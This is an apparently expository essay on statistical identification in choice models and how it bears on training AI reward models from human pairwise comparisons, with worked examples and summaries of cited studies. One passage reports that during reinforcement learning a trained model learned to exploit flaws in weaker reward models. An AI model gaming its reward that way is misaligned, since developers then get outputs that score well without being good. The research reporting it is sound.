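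Suppose that 69 percent of the tax workers and 50 percent of the others pick the correct answer, and that tax workers rate the error one point higher on average. Within each group the ratings have a variance of 2. People who rate the error as more serious pick the correct answer more often: among annotators from outside tax, a rating two points above the group's average goes with a 70 percent chance of picking it. If the noise terms all follow normal distributions, each row of this table fits these facts exactly, with $A = 1$ throughout:

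| Explanation | $B$ | $\Gamma$ | Variance of $\nu$ | Variance of $\eta$ | Variance of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax experience matters only because it makes the error seem more serious | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Seriousness counts double, and tax workers otherwise lean toward the warm answer | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ratings contain no error, and half the effect of tax experience has nothing to do with seriousness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |

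Adding annotators would not help to choose between the rows. The rows also imply different reasons for tax workers' choices, but that is a separate subject.

The analyst does not observe $u$. A choice shows only whether $u$ is positive, so the data determine coefficients only relative to the size of the unexplained part of utility. The variance of $\varepsilon$, in the last column of the table, differs from row to row, but fixing it at 1 does not remove the ambiguity. Doing so means dividing $B$ and $\Gamma$ in each row by the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, which gives the pairs 0 and 0.58, −0.71 and 1.41, and 0.27 and 0.27. These pairs all obey the normalization and still give the same probabilities.

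Let $s$ be the standard deviation of $\Gamma\nu + \varepsilon$, the whole unexplained part of utility. The choices and ratings identify $T/s$ instead of $T$, and $\Gamma\sigma_\nu^2/s$ instead of $\Gamma\sigma_\nu^2$. With the variance of $\varepsilon$ set to 1, $s$ equals $\sqrt{\Gamma^2\sigma_\nu^2 + 1}$, which adds no unknowns or equations, so there are still four unknowns and three equations.

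In principle, the exact shape of the choice curve could supply the missing equation. In a logit, $\varepsilon$ doesn't follow a normal distribution, so the shape depends slightly on how much of the noise comes from $\nu$ and how much from $\varepsilon$. Vij and Walker leave this information out by using only variances and covariances, which seems wise. Analysts assume Gumbel noise mainly because it gives a convenient formula, and an estimate of $\Gamma$ that depended on the curve's finest details would be only as reliable as that assumption.

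The data do rule out some values, because variances cannot be negative. In the units of the table, $\Gamma$ must lie between 0.5 and 4, and $B$ between −3 and 0.5. So if the model is right, annotators who see the error as more serious lean toward the correct answer, but the data don't determine even the sign of the direct effect of tax experience.

### Ways to supply the missing equation

The analyst can assume that $B$ is zero. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, because it keeps $x$ out of the utility equation. Then $\Gamma = T/A = 1$, both variances are 1, and only the first row of the table fits. The restriction must be justified from outside the data. If tax workers prefer short answers because they read so many long ones, for example, $B$ is not zero and the estimate of $\Gamma$ is wrong. The restriction is also useless if $A$ is zero, because $T/A$ is undefined. The Swiss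 model relies on this kind of restriction by letting education, parents and the other background facts affect the choice of transport only through the attitude.

A second indicator can also distinguish between the rows of the table. Suppose annotators also rate how much harm the wrong date could do, and tax workers' harm ratings average 0.8 points higher. If both ratings reflect the same latent variable, the second loading must be 0.8, because $A$ is 1. Within each group, the two ratings can vary together only because of $\nu$, so their covariance is $0.8\sigma_\nu^2$. A covariance of 0.8 would imply $\sigma_\nu^2 = 1$, as in the first row, and a covariance of 0.4 would imply $\sigma_\nu^2 = 0.5$, as in the second.

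The harm rating brings two new unknowns, its loading and its error variance, but four new equations, so one equation is left over to test the model. Here, if the model is right, the covariance between utility and the harm rating should be 0.8 times the covariance between utility and the seriousness rating. If it isn't, the two ratings do not reflect one latent variable in the way the model assumes.

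This requires the errors in the two ratings to be independent, but some people give high ratings to everything, which makes the errors correlated. Suppose the true variance of $\nu$ is 0.5 and this habit adds 0.4 to the covariance between the ratings. The analyst would then see a covariance of 0.8 and conclude that $\Gamma$ is 1 instead of 2. The test would not detect the mistake, because the leftover equation still holds as long as the habit is unrelated to the choice between the answers.

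Finally, the analyst may know the error variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ from another source. If it is known to be 1, the first row is again the right one. Vij and Walker know the value in their simulations because they generated the data. A developer could ask annotators to rate the same pair twice, some weeks apart, and estimate the error variance from how much the ratings differ, though this would miss a habit of rating everything highly, which would affect both ratings. A wrong value can bias the results badly. If the true error variance is 1 and the analyst assumes 1.5, the estimate of $\Gamma$ doubles.

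Setting $\sigma_\eta$ to 1 only chooses a unit in the ordered probit, but with a continuous rating it is a factual claim, because the rating already has a unit. Replacing the continuous rating with a five-point one removes $\sigma_\eta$ as an unknown, but it also removes an equation, because the analyst can no longer observe the variance of the underlying response. The ratings then identify $A$ only relative to the spread of that response, and three equations remain for the four unknowns $A$, $B$, $\Gamma$ and the variance of $\nu$.

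For models with many latent variables, Vij and Walker (2024), in *Hybrid choice models: the identification problem*, first check the latent variable model without the choices, then check the choice model as if the latent variables were observed. Passing both checks is sufficient for the whole model to be identified, but not necessary. The tax example with $B = 0$ fails the first check because the single rating cannot separate the variances of $\nu$ and $\eta$ without the choices, but the model is still identified because the rating and choices together can separate them.

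### Identified in theory but not in the sample

To see how well such models perform in samples of realistic size, Vij and Walker (2016) generated artificial data on bicycle ownership. In their simulated population, age affects ownership directly and also through two latent variables, concern for the environment and susceptibility to peer influence. Gender matters only through concern for the environment. Each latent variable has one indicator, with a known loading and a known error variance, so the model is identified in theory. They created 100 datasets of each size and fitted both the joint model and its reduced form, which can estimate only the combined effect of age. The table gives the average estimates:

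| People in each dataset | Direct effect of age (true value −0.45) | Combined effect, joint model (true value 0.38) | Combined effect, reduced form (true value 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.77 | 2.19 | 0.37 |
| 200 | −0.93 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 500 | −0.47 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | −0.47 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With 100 people, the joint model was not identified in seven of the datasets, and its estimates in the others varied greatly. The reported t-statistic implies a standard deviation of about 32 for the direct effect, so a few extreme estimates probably account for much of the average of −9.77. The reduced form still got the combined effect right on average with 100 people, helped by the fact that Vij and Walker set the variance of its random term to the true value, which an analyst with real data wouldn't know. A sample can therefore be large enough to estimate a fact's overall effect but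 far too small to divide that effect into parts.

The sample size a model needs depends heavily on its structure. In another of their simulations, a person's true age affects bicycle ownership, but the data contain age recorded with error and one indicator of true age. There is only one latent variable, and recorded age has no effect of its own (an exclusion restriction). The joint model's estimate of the effect of true age averaged 0.30, the correct value, at every sample size from 100 to 1,000.

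A large sample with little variation can be as uninformative as a small one. *Practical and empirical identifiability of hybrid discrete choice models* (Raveau, Yáñez and Ortúzar, 2012) uses simulated data to test how well analysts can recover the true parameters. It finds serious problems when the data vary little and when the normalization uses arbitrary values. The choice part of the model is more robust to both than the latent variable part, which is awkward for anyone who adds indicators to learn about the latent variables.

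Variation between the options matters too. Choice models use only the differences between options. *A Monte Carlo analysis to explore the effect of data richness* lists this among the suspected causes of confounded effects. If the two AI answers in nearly every pair were equally accurate, even a very large number of comparisons would show little about how much annotators care about accuracy.

The finding on normalization is more surprising, since every valid normalization gives the same likelihood, but a poor reference indicator can still cause trouble in practice. Suppose the reference indicator in the Swiss survey had been the statement about showing beautiful things, which has a loading of 0.09. The analyst would then have had to express every other loading as a multiple of that one. The loading of the fuel price statement would have been about 11 in absolute value, but very uncertain,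 because the calculation divides by a number that might be zero.

Raveau and colleagues recommend fixing the variances in the structural equations instead, as Bhat and Dubey do. This avoids the weak-indicator problem, but the analyst must also choose a sign to set the direction of the scale. Bierlaire and colleagues prefer the reference indicator because its results are easier to interpret. The two recommendations are compatible as long as the reference indicator is strongly related to the latent variable, which the analyst can check by trying another indicator.

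### How too few draws hide the problem

An unidentified model should have a flat likelihood, but simulation can hide the flatness. *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods* (Chiou and Walker, 2007) shows how this happens in the mixed logit, a logit with random terms or coefficients that vary between people. The reduced form of a hybrid choice model has this structure.

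In the extreme case, the software takes a single random draw per person and treats it as that person's actual value of $\nu$. The random term is then an ordinary explanatory variable with made-up values, and the model is a plain logit, whose likelihood has a single peak.

In the tax example, one draw per annotator would only appear to solve the counting problem. The made-up variable's coefficient would estimate $\sigma_\nu$ in the rating equation and $\Gamma\sigma_\nu$ in the choice equation, and dividing the second by the first would give a value for $\Gamma$. That value would be meaningless, because both coefficients would normally be close to zero and reflect only chance. As the number of draws increases, the simulated likelihood approaches the true one and the flat ridge appears, but with a moderate number of draws a false peak may remain.

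One of Chiou and Walker's examples uses real data on 434 households choosing among five telephone services, two measured and three flat-rate. The model has one random term for each group, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ for measured and $\sigma_2$ for flat-rate services. In theory the data determine only $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$. With 2,000 random draws, the software nevertheless estimated $\sigma_1$ at 0.81, with a standard error just as large, and $\sigma_2$ at 2.91, with a standard error of 0.94. An analyst would conclude that households have shared tastes for flat-rate services but not for measured ones. With 5,000 draws the estimates were 3.07 and 0.24, which supports the opposite conclusion. The log-likelihoods were almost equal, at −472.73 and −472.66. The problem became visible only with 2,000 Halton draws, which cover a distribution more evenly than random draws.

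Too few draws can also spoil a model that the data do identify. Chiou and Walker simulated choices among five options, three of which share a random term with a true standard deviation of 2. They obtained these estimates, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Random draws per person | 50 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 (0.25) | 0.00 (0.02) |
| 10 | 0.76 (0.85) | 0.15 (0.06) |
| 100 | no convergence | 1.77 (0.22) |
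| 1,000 | no convergence | 2.38 (0.32) |

Fifty people are too few to distinguish one large value of the standard deviation from another, but with 10 draws the software still returns an estimate. With 10,000 people the model is identified, yet 10 draws give an estimate of 0.15, which is far from the true value despite its small standard error.

Most applied studies of the time used 200 to 300 draws. In one simulated dataset with 2,000 observations and several random coefficients, even 2,000 random draws were too few to expose the problem. Chiou and Walker conclude that no fixed number is safe, and that analysts should raise the number of draws and check whether both the estimates and their standard errors stay stable. The standard errors need particular attention because, in that dataset, many of them roughly doubled or more between 250 and 2,000 random draws, while most of the estimates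 changed only moderately.

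## What comparisons alone leave undetermined in a reward model

A reward model trained only on comparisons is a choice model without indicators, so it has the equation for $u$ but no measurement equation for $m$. Comparisons alone don't determine the origin and unit of the scores, though a developer can set those by convention. They also leave open questions about what annotators noticed, how settled their preferences are and whether they agree with one another.

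### Origin and unit

Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and add to every score an amount $c(x)$ that may differ from prompt to prompt. The difference between two answers stays the same:

$$[r(x, y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_2) + c(x)] = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2).$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. A dataset with a million prompts therefore leaves a million zero points undetermined. Suppose two tax answers score 2 and 1, and two poems score 5 and 4. The better answer wins 73 percent of the time in both pairs, but the comparisons provide no evidence that the worse poem is better than the better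 tax answer. The network gives all four a definite score, but the difference in level between poems and tax answers comes from how the network was initialized and how it generalizes.

The unit is arbitrary for another reason. Let $k$ measure how closely an annotator's choices follow the reward:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Multiplying all rewards by 3 and dividing $k$ by 3 leaves every choice probability unchanged. A 73 percent preference may therefore reflect a reward gap of 1 judged by a careful annotator ($k = 1$) or a gap of 3 judged by a careless one ($k = 1/3$). Ordinary Bradley–Terry training hides this ambiguity by setting $k$ to 1 for everyone.

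With several identified annotators, an analyst can tell from the data which are noisier than others. If one annotator's log-odds of preferring answer 1 are consistently twice another's, the first has twice the reliability $k$. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates rewards and reliabilities together, with $k = 1$ for an ideal worker, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who deliberately picks the worse answer. It fixes the origin by centering the rewards and the unit by setting their root-mean-square to 1. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability would still leave the predicted choices unchanged. An analyst can rule out that reversal only by assuming that most workers are trying to pick the better answer.

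The method also requires everyone to share the same rewards. An honest annotator who values warmth over accuracy would look like a saboteur in a group that cares mostly about accuracy. One number per person also can't show that someone takes more care with tax questions than with poetry, a limitation that Liu and colleagues point out.

### Close calls, hidden differences and real disagreement

Noise can also vary from one pair of answers to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of preferring one answer as

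$$\ell = d + k\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that annotators would see if they took in everything relevant, $k$ is the attention they give to it, and $d$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for the longer or friendlier answer. An even split can mean that two answers are equally good. It can also mean that one is much better in a way few people notice. Xing calls such pairs "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Bradley–Terry treats both as a small difference in reward.

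In the tax example, 70 percent of annotators prefer the warm answer with the wrong date, so the log-odds of preferring the accurate answer are $\ell = -0.85$. Annotators may value the accurate answer less, with a reward difference of $\Delta = -0.85$, full attention ($k = 1$) and no default ($d = 0$). Or they may value it more, with $\Delta = 2$, but give that difference only a quarter of full attention ($k = 0.25$) and have a default of $d = -1.35$ in favor of warmth, since $-1.35 + 0.25 \times 2 = -0.85$. Xing shows that any rewards and any non-negative attention fit the comparisons perfectly if $d = \ell - k\Delta$ for each pair. A larger network or more comparisons would therefore not show which explanation is right.

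Low attention increases the number of labels needed, even when the analyst knows how low it is. Suppose the analyst knows the reward difference is either 1 or −1 and wants to be wrong about the sign at most 5 percent of the time. Xing's lower bound is 4 labels with full attention and 325 with a tenth of it.

Different data can resolve part of the ambiguity. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers three sources of a split vote: annotators who waver, annotators with settled but opposite views, and annotators who have no preference but must choose anyway. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall split. A 70–30 split could come from 40 percent who firmly prefer the warmer answer and 60 percent who choose at random. Letting annotators abstain would reveal those with no preference.

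A developer can distinguish uncertainty from settled disagreement by asking the same people the same question twice. With a 70–30 split, two different annotators disagree 42 percent of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$). If individual annotators also contradict themselves 42 percent of the time, they are all equally unsure, whereas if they never contradict themselves, there are two settled camps. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, with answers coded as +1 or −1, the rate of disagreement between annotators minus the rate of self-contradiction equals half the variance across annotators in their average answer. The proof assumes that a second judgment is independent of the first given the annotator's underlying view, so annotators who remember their earlier answer would make the disagreement look more settled than it is. The paper tests the method only on synthetic data.

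Asking people to repeat a comparison wouldn't show whether those who chose a warm answer with a wrong date overlooked the error or didn't mind it. Someone who doesn't know the right date will miss the error both times, and choosing the same answer twice will look like a settled preference for the warm answer.

### Two anchor labels

When annotators disagree about a pair, Bradley–Terry can express it only by moving the two scores closer together. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, so that an answer can have a high average and still divide people. The preference probability becomes

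$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right).$$

Adding a constant to both means does not change the choice probability. Neither does multiplying both means and both standard deviations by a positive number $c$, because $c$ cancels from the fraction. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states these invariances for a single constant and a single factor. When annotators compare answers only within a prompt, the constant and the factor can both differ from prompt to prompt.

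Comparisons among two or three answers also supply too few probabilities to determine each answer's mean and standard deviation. Two answers have two means and two standard deviations. Fixing the origin and unit of the scale leaves two unknowns, but the pair supplies only one probability. Three answers leave four unknowns for three probabilities. Four answers, compared in all six pairings, are the fewest that supply as many probabilities as unknowns. With one pair per prompt, the network can separate means from standard deviations only under the assumption that similar answers to different prompts have similar values of both.

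Fang and colleagues add anchor labels, which state whether a single answer exceeds a fixed quality threshold. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that an answer exceeds a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and an upper threshold $\tau_2$. Under the Gaussian model,

$$q_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_1}{s}\right), \qquad q_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_2}{s}\right).$$

Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the values at which $\Phi$ equals $q_1$ and $q_2$. Then $r - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r - \tau_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

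$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

If an answer exceeds a threshold of −1 with probability 0.84 and a threshold of +1 with probability 0.16, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, because $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84 and $\Phi(-1)$ is about 0.16. The standard deviation is $2/2 = 1$ and the mean is $-1 + 1 = 0$. A second answer with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 would have $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = -0.5$, which give the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. Comparisons between the two answers would split evenly and would not show that the second is more divisive.

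One threshold would fix the origin but not the unit, because multiplying every standard deviation and every mean's distance from the threshold by the same factor would leave all probabilities unchanged. The second threshold fixes the unit.

The two labels together amount to an answer on a three-point scale: below both thresholds, between them, or above both. The probability of the middle category is

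$$q_1 - q_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_2 - r}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_1 - r}{s}\right).$$

This is the ordered probit measurement equation from the Swiss travel survey, with the mean reward in place of $Dz$. In the Swiss model, the analyst estimates the thresholds and fixes the unit elsewhere. Here the analyst fixes the thresholds, which sets the unit, so the model can estimate a separate noise level for every answer.

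### Do anchor labels work in practice?

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagree: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, with about 8,000, 9,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons. In PersonalLLM the "annotators" are ten reward models. For anchor labels, the researchers used three automated judges, namely a Skywork reward model and two DeepSeek language models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a test of how often a model scores the better of two answers higher, for models built on Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters:

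| Training data | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority votes | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | V4-Pro anchors | V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

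The best anchored model beats the best unanchored one by 8.4 points on MultiPref and by 0.4 to 2.5 points on the other datasets. Two of the three unanchored models do worse than chance on MultiPref. On a second test, PPE-P, the gains are between 0 and 1.2 points. Larger models show a similar pattern. With eight billion parameters, the best anchored model reaches 83.1 percent on MultiPref, against 78.3 percent for the plain Gaussian model, but on HelpSteer2 the lead is only 88.8 to 88.2.

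The anchored models also did well when Fang and colleagues used them to select or train other models, with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model judging quality. During reinforcement learning, performance soon deteriorated with the Gaussian model without anchors and with the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, as the model being trained learned to exploit their flaws. Performance remained stable with the anchored models.

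These results show that anchor labels can help, but not that they help by fixing the scale. The labels also carry a judge's knowledge of which answers are good. The Skywork model scores 93.1 percent on RewardBench, far above any of the small models in the table, so some of the improvement may come from imitating it. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because a three-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 with V4-Flash's labels reached 83.8 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for V4-Flash itself and 79.4 percent for Bradley–Terry without the labels. But combining two imperfect sources of information could also produce this gain. A better control would give a Bradley–Terry model the same anchor labels while keeping its noise fixed, since none of the baselines in the experiments use the labels.

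The theorem's premises are also doubtful here. It assumes that the anchor labels and the comparisons reflect the same utility with the same noise, but in the first three datasets people made the comparisons and machines made the labels. The Skywork model gives an answer the same score every time, and Fang and colleagues ran the DeepSeek judges at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness. The probability that a given answer exceeds a threshold is then essentially 0 or 1, and the formula for $s$ no longer works. The standard deviation that the network learns from such labels mostly reflects how badly it predicts the judge, which may differ from how much people disagree.

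The thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the judge's scores on the training data, so a quarter of the answers count as good and a quarter as bad, even if all are excellent. The unit of reward is specific to that judge and dataset, so a mean of 1 in a model trained on MultiPref need not correspond to a mean of 1 in a model trained on HelpSteer2.

Human anchor labels would be closer to what the theorem requires, but annotators also differ in how strict they are. If two answers have mean scores of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the model predicts that 76 percent of annotators prefer the first. But if half of each variance comes from general strictness, which shifts both scores together, that half cancels when one person compares the answers, and the true share is 84 percent. Because the anchor labels determine $r$ and $s$ without any comparisons, a developer can test for this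 mismatch by checking whether those values predict the comparisons.

The method recovers the true means and standard deviations when Fang and colleagues simulate labels from the same utility distributions that determine the comparisons. This supports the theorem but doesn't show that the machine-made labels satisfy its premises.

### When no single reward fits

In the cases so far, some reward could reproduce the observed choices, but this isn't always possible. Suppose annotators compare each pair of three answers equally often. A is a dense expert answer, B is plain and good, and C is plain and bad. The annotators prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent, and B to C 88 percent. On the log-odds scale, these are leads of 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2.0, A should lead C by 2.4, but it leads by only 0.4, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.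 In general, as Xing shows, a perfect fit exists only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons.

Bradley–Terry training still produces scores of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. These rank B first, although most annotators prefer A to each of the others, because the fit matches each answer's average win rate. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, while B wins 64 percent, the average of 40 percent against A and 88 percent against C. Ranking options by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule from social choice theory.

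Whether this ranking is a mistake depends on what produced the percentages, which the comparisons alone don't determine. In Xing's version of the example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the fit demotes A, the best answer, because annotators find it hard to judge. But the same percentages would arise if 60 percent of annotators ranked A first, 40 percent ranked it last, and 88 percent preferred B to C. In that case, B might be a sensible compromise.

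The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collects. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest available match to the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If nobody had compared A with C, scores of 2.4, 2.0 and 0 would fit perfectly and A would rank first.

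A reward model can fit comparisons perfectly even if its scores don't measure value. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds automatically if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. An answer's fitted score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second. A general liking for familiar formatting would add a fixed bonus to some answers. A reward model can fit that bonus exactly, because the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would still sum to zero.

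When annotators have different tastes, their pooled preferences can form a cycle. If three annotators rank three answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, then two-thirds prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. A single reward fits these preferences best by scoring all three answers equally, which predicts an even split on every pair even though no annotator is indifferent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these percentages to divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts: error that arises when the network's features fail to distinguish answers that people judge differently, and error that arises when the features do distinguish them but the pooled preferences fit no single reward.

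Dong and colleagues argue that richer features reduce the first part of the error and increase the second, so a medium-sized representation may be best. In their experiments, which include ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate size. But a network with richer features can still give the same scores as a simpler one if its final layer is flexible enough, so with unlimited data and perfect training, its total error can't be higher. The rise at large sizes more likely comes from limited data or imperfect training than from conflicts between annotators.

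Xing looked for inconsistent loops in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. These loops accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5 percent expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). So a single score per model is not exactly right, but it loses only about 0.001 bits of information per vote after allowing for chance. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where errors may be harder to see, but pooling different people and prompts can produce the same pattern. A small average error is also weak evidence about particular answers, because each score averages over everything a model wrote.

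### Which gaps matter in use

The arbitrary zero for each prompt does no harm when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. It is also harmless in reinforcement learning. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}.$$

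Adding $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ multiplies the numerator and denominator of the logit probability by $e^{c(x)/\lambda}$, which cancels, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies for each prompt. The zero matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to filter training data with one cutoff or to withhold answers that are not good enough. For the second use, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets annotators reject all the answers and fixes the reward of that option at 0, as in McFadden's choice models. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the logit with $\lambda = 1$ predicts that annotators reject both 21 percent of the time. Adding 1 to both rewards lowers this to 9 percent, so the rejection rate determines the level of the rewards. A positive reward then means that an answer is acceptable for that prompt, though annotators may accept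 a weaker answer to a harder question.

The overall scale of the rewards matters little, since doubling both $\lambda$ and every reward gives the same trained model. Differences in scale between prompts matter more. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the true reward gap between them is 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Training should then raise the share of the better answer to 88 percent. If inattentive annotators shrink the fitted gap to 0.2 on tax questions, the share rises only to 60 percent. Picking the answer with the higher score would still work, because the order is right. This is one reason a reward model can be good for picking answers but poor for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate ranking is always optimal for picking the best of several answers, but that in reinforcement learning a reward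 model with such a ranking can do worse than a less accurate one.

Reversed rankings harm both uses. If most annotators prefer the warm answer because they overlook the wrong date, best-of-several selection will pick it and reinforcement learning will make such answers more common. Better normalization would not help. Neither would repeated judgments, an option to abstain, or anchor labels from the same annotators, since people who miss the error will miss it in each of these formats. The developer would need evidence of what the annotators noticed.

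## Free text as a measurement

Critiques are the obvious source of evidence about what annotators noticed. How a critique relates to the annotator's choice determines whether it can serve as an indicator, as an attitude rating does in a hybrid choice model.

### Three roles for the text

Let $y$ again stand for the annotator's choice and $m$ for the critique. If the critique is an indicator, a latent judgment $z$ produces both:

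$$p(y, m \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(m \mid z)\, f(z \mid x)\, dz.$$

This is the hybrid choice model's likelihood with a single indicator. It assumes conditional independence and, in particular, that the text does not influence the choice.

If the critique is a mediator, the text comes first and the choice depends on it:

$$p(y, m \mid x) = p(m \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, m).$$

In a generative reward model, the written critique does the job that $z$ does in a hybrid choice model. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that reads a single answer, writes a critique and then gives a score that depends on the critique. Because the critique and the score vary between runs, *IRPM* averages the Bradley–Terry probability over many sampled scores. Suppose the accurate answer about the tax deadline always scores 5, while the warm answer scores 3 when the critique catches the wrong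 date and 7 when it doesn't. If 70 percent of critiques catch it, the model prefers the accurate answer with probability $0.7 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \times 0.12$, or 65 percent.

The mediator formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two variables, so a good fit is not evidence that the text affects the choice. Changing the text shows whether it does. In the earlier example, half of the annotators notice the wrong date, and 70 percent of those mention an error. Annotators who mention an error pick the accurate answer 80 percent of the time, and the rest pick it 42 percent of the time, so the accurate answer is picked 55 percent of the time overall. If a developer edited every human critique to mention the error, that share would stay at 55 percent, because the annotators have already chosen. In a generative reward model with the same probabilities, making the same edit before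 the model gives its verdict would raise the share to 80 percent.

The third possibility is to use the critique as a covariate in the choice equation, alongside the other explanatory variables. The analyst then fits only $p(y \mid x, m)$ and does not model where the text comes from. This treats the text as an exact measurement that the choice did not influence. Attitude ratings used this way bring in measurement error, and Vij and Hess warn that they may also be correlated with unobserved influences on the choice. A more basic problem with critiques is that many state the verdict. "Answer 1 is better" predicts the choice almost perfectly but gives no information about accuracy or warmth. A reward model also has no human critiques of new answers, just as a forecaster has no ratings for people outside the survey.

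### Open-ended answers in a commuting model

Travel researchers have tried replacing agreement scales with free-text answers. Baburajan, de Abreu e Silva and Pereira (2022), in *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys*, asked 3,002 people in the US to choose between a regular car, a private autonomous vehicle and a shared one for their commute. Each person received one of three questionnaires at random. The first measured attitudes with five-point agreement statements. The second used only open questions, such as "Do you believe that Autonomous Vehicles are useful? Explain why." The third put two open questions before the agreement statements, but the model used only the ratings.

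To turn the text into numbers, the researchers corrected the spelling, merged negations such as "don't trust" into single terms, removed filler words and reduced the remaining words to their stems. This shortened the average answer from about 21 words to 8. They then used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together into topics and represents each answer as a mixture of them. This produced four topics for the answers about ease of use and seven for those about usefulness. The leading words of one topic were the stems of "accident", "human", "traffic", "reduce" and "help". Such topics capture an answer's subject better than the writer's opinion of it, since people who expect fewer accidents and people who expect more will use many of the same words.

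In the choice model, each latent attitude is a weighted sum of a person's topic shares or ratings, plus normal noise, and the attitudes enter a logit with the person's background and the features of the options:

$$p(y \mid x, m) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, f(z \mid m)\, dz.$$

The model uses people's written answers to determine the attitude, so the text is a covariate even though the attitude is a latent variable. In a measurement equation, the attitude would determine the answers, but nothing in this model requires the attitude to explain what people wrote.

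On held-out data, the separate models for the three questionnaires predicted 55 percent of choices correctly with ratings alone, 56 percent with ratings that followed open questions, and 47 percent with text alone. Baburajan and colleagues conclude that ratings work better and suggest that the text cleaning may explain the difference. But half of the ratings-only group chose the regular car, compared with 39 percent of the text group, so always guessing "regular car" would have been right more often for the ratings-only group. The models improved on that guess by about 15 points with ratings after open questions, 7 with text, and 5 with ratings alone, so by this measure text did no worse than ratings alone.

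Random assignment should have made the groups similar, but the researchers replaced anyone in the text group who wrote fewer than seven words in response to an open question. The text group was younger on average than the ratings-only group (37 against 41) and had more people with a bachelor's degree (24 percent against 17). Requiring a written explanation probably changed who stayed in the sample, and therefore the choices recorded. Developers who discard comparisons with short or empty critiques run the same risk.

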